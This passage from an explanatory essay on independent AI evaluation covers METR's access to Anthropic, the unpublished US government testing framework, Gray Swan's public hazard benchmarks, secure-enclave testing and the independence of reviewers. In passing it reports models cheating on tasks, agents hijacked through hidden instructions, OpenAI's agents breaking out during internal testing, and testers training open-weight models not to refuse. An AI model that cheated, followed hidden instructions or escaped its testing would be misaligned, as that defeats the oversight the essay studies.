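METR has more freedom under the newest arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and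 dispute the decision publicly.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents broad access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing information that could help attackers or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But only METR has this access. UA.News reports that SecureBio, which does narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

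These arrangements also depend on the companies' willingness to use them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors.

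### Tests that only the government sees

The US government's voluntary testing framework gives the public much less information. In June 2026, an executive order asked companies to let federal officials examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House would not disclose who had seen the finished framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests cover hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

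The framework was still unpublished in September, and CBS News found no indication then of when it might come out. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions and detailed results confidential, especially for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. A company may also be more willing to hand over such a model for testing if it knows the results will stay private. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know what standard a model has to meet or which companies took part.

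The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The request is modest because officials could publish the rules without publishing any company's results. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether every company faces the same standard, or what happens if a model does badly.

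In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and called the process "productive", but his remarks don't reveal what officials tested or found. Government testing can be more transparent than this. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, published its results for Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement.

### What outsiders can test alone

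Outsiders don't need a developer's permission to test a model that is on sale. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, announced a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. Some measure chemical and biological abilities, how often models cheat on tasks, and how easily someone can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads.

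Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, so no developer decides what to redact, and it lets others examine and reuse the results. But it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes AI models as well as chips. In its first results, five Anthropic and OpenAI models had the lowest cheating rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Gray Swan publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but its figures would be more convincing if someone with no customers in the industry reproduced them.

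Independent testers usually get a model with its safeguards on. They can measure how often it refuses and how easily people get around the refusals, but when it refuses a question about pathogens, they can't tell whether it could answer correctly without the safeguards.

Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because testers can train them not to refuse. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists 15 METR evaluation reports. METR produced only three without any company involvement, all on DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download.

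Without the company's help, outsiders also can't test a model that only its staff use, see how it trained the model, or compare their results with its unpublished ones. They can't test a model until it is released, which is too late to influence the decision to release it.

If a developer and an evaluator cooperate, they can test a model without the developer seeing the prompts or the evaluator seeing the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety prompts. Both sides first approved the code for the test. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's computing hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

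This keeps private questions from passing through a developer's servers in readable form. The public still has to trust AVERI's grading, and Google had to agree to the test.

### When a reviewer's word is enough

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's agents did break out during internal testing. To vouch for a company's verdict, a reviewer needs access to the unreleased model, a version without refusals, the raw test results, and staff who can answer questions.

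The reviewer also has to make clear what it checked. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. Readers would then know which claims evaluators had tested. This would help avoid misunderstandings about METR's May review, which covered the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons.

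NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as working without uniform rules and having much less power than the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

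The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does little to settle whether limited disclosure can replace publication. It commits each company to using an outside auditor or evaluator who reports to a committee of its board, but it doesn't create a common auditor or set a single method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

**Freedom to publish.** A reviewer that softens its conclusions to stay on good terms with a company can mislead readers more than a company that vetoes critical reviews. Suppose 20 of 100 risk reports are unsound and a reviewer catches 16 of them. It approves the 80 sound reports and the 4 it missed, so about 5% of approved reports are unsound. If companies veto all 16 critical reviews, that figure doesn't change, and anyone who knew the reviews were under way can ask what happened to them. But if the reviewer turns 8 of the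 16 criticisms into approvals, 12 of the 92 approved reports are unsound, or about 13%, and readers have no sign that the reviewer changed its conclusions.

A reviewer should therefore be able to announce when a review starts and disclose if the company ends it early. METR could announce the start of its reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports, but it could not disclose early exits from the Frontier Risk Report because companies were allowed to withdraw silently.

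When a company redacts material, readers need to know where it did so, why, and whether the reviewer thinks the missing text affects the conclusion. METR's March review included nearly all of this information without revealing anything sensitive, so companies would have trouble arguing that providing it is impractical.

Even a review team that meets all these conditions has limited time and expertise. Reed and colleagues could find the flaw in OpenAI's virology test without being chosen as reviewers because OpenAI had published enough detail. A trusted reviewer can more easily replace public scrutiny of hazardous questions and transcripts, which few people should see anyway, than of scores and reasoning, where any specialist might spot a mistake.
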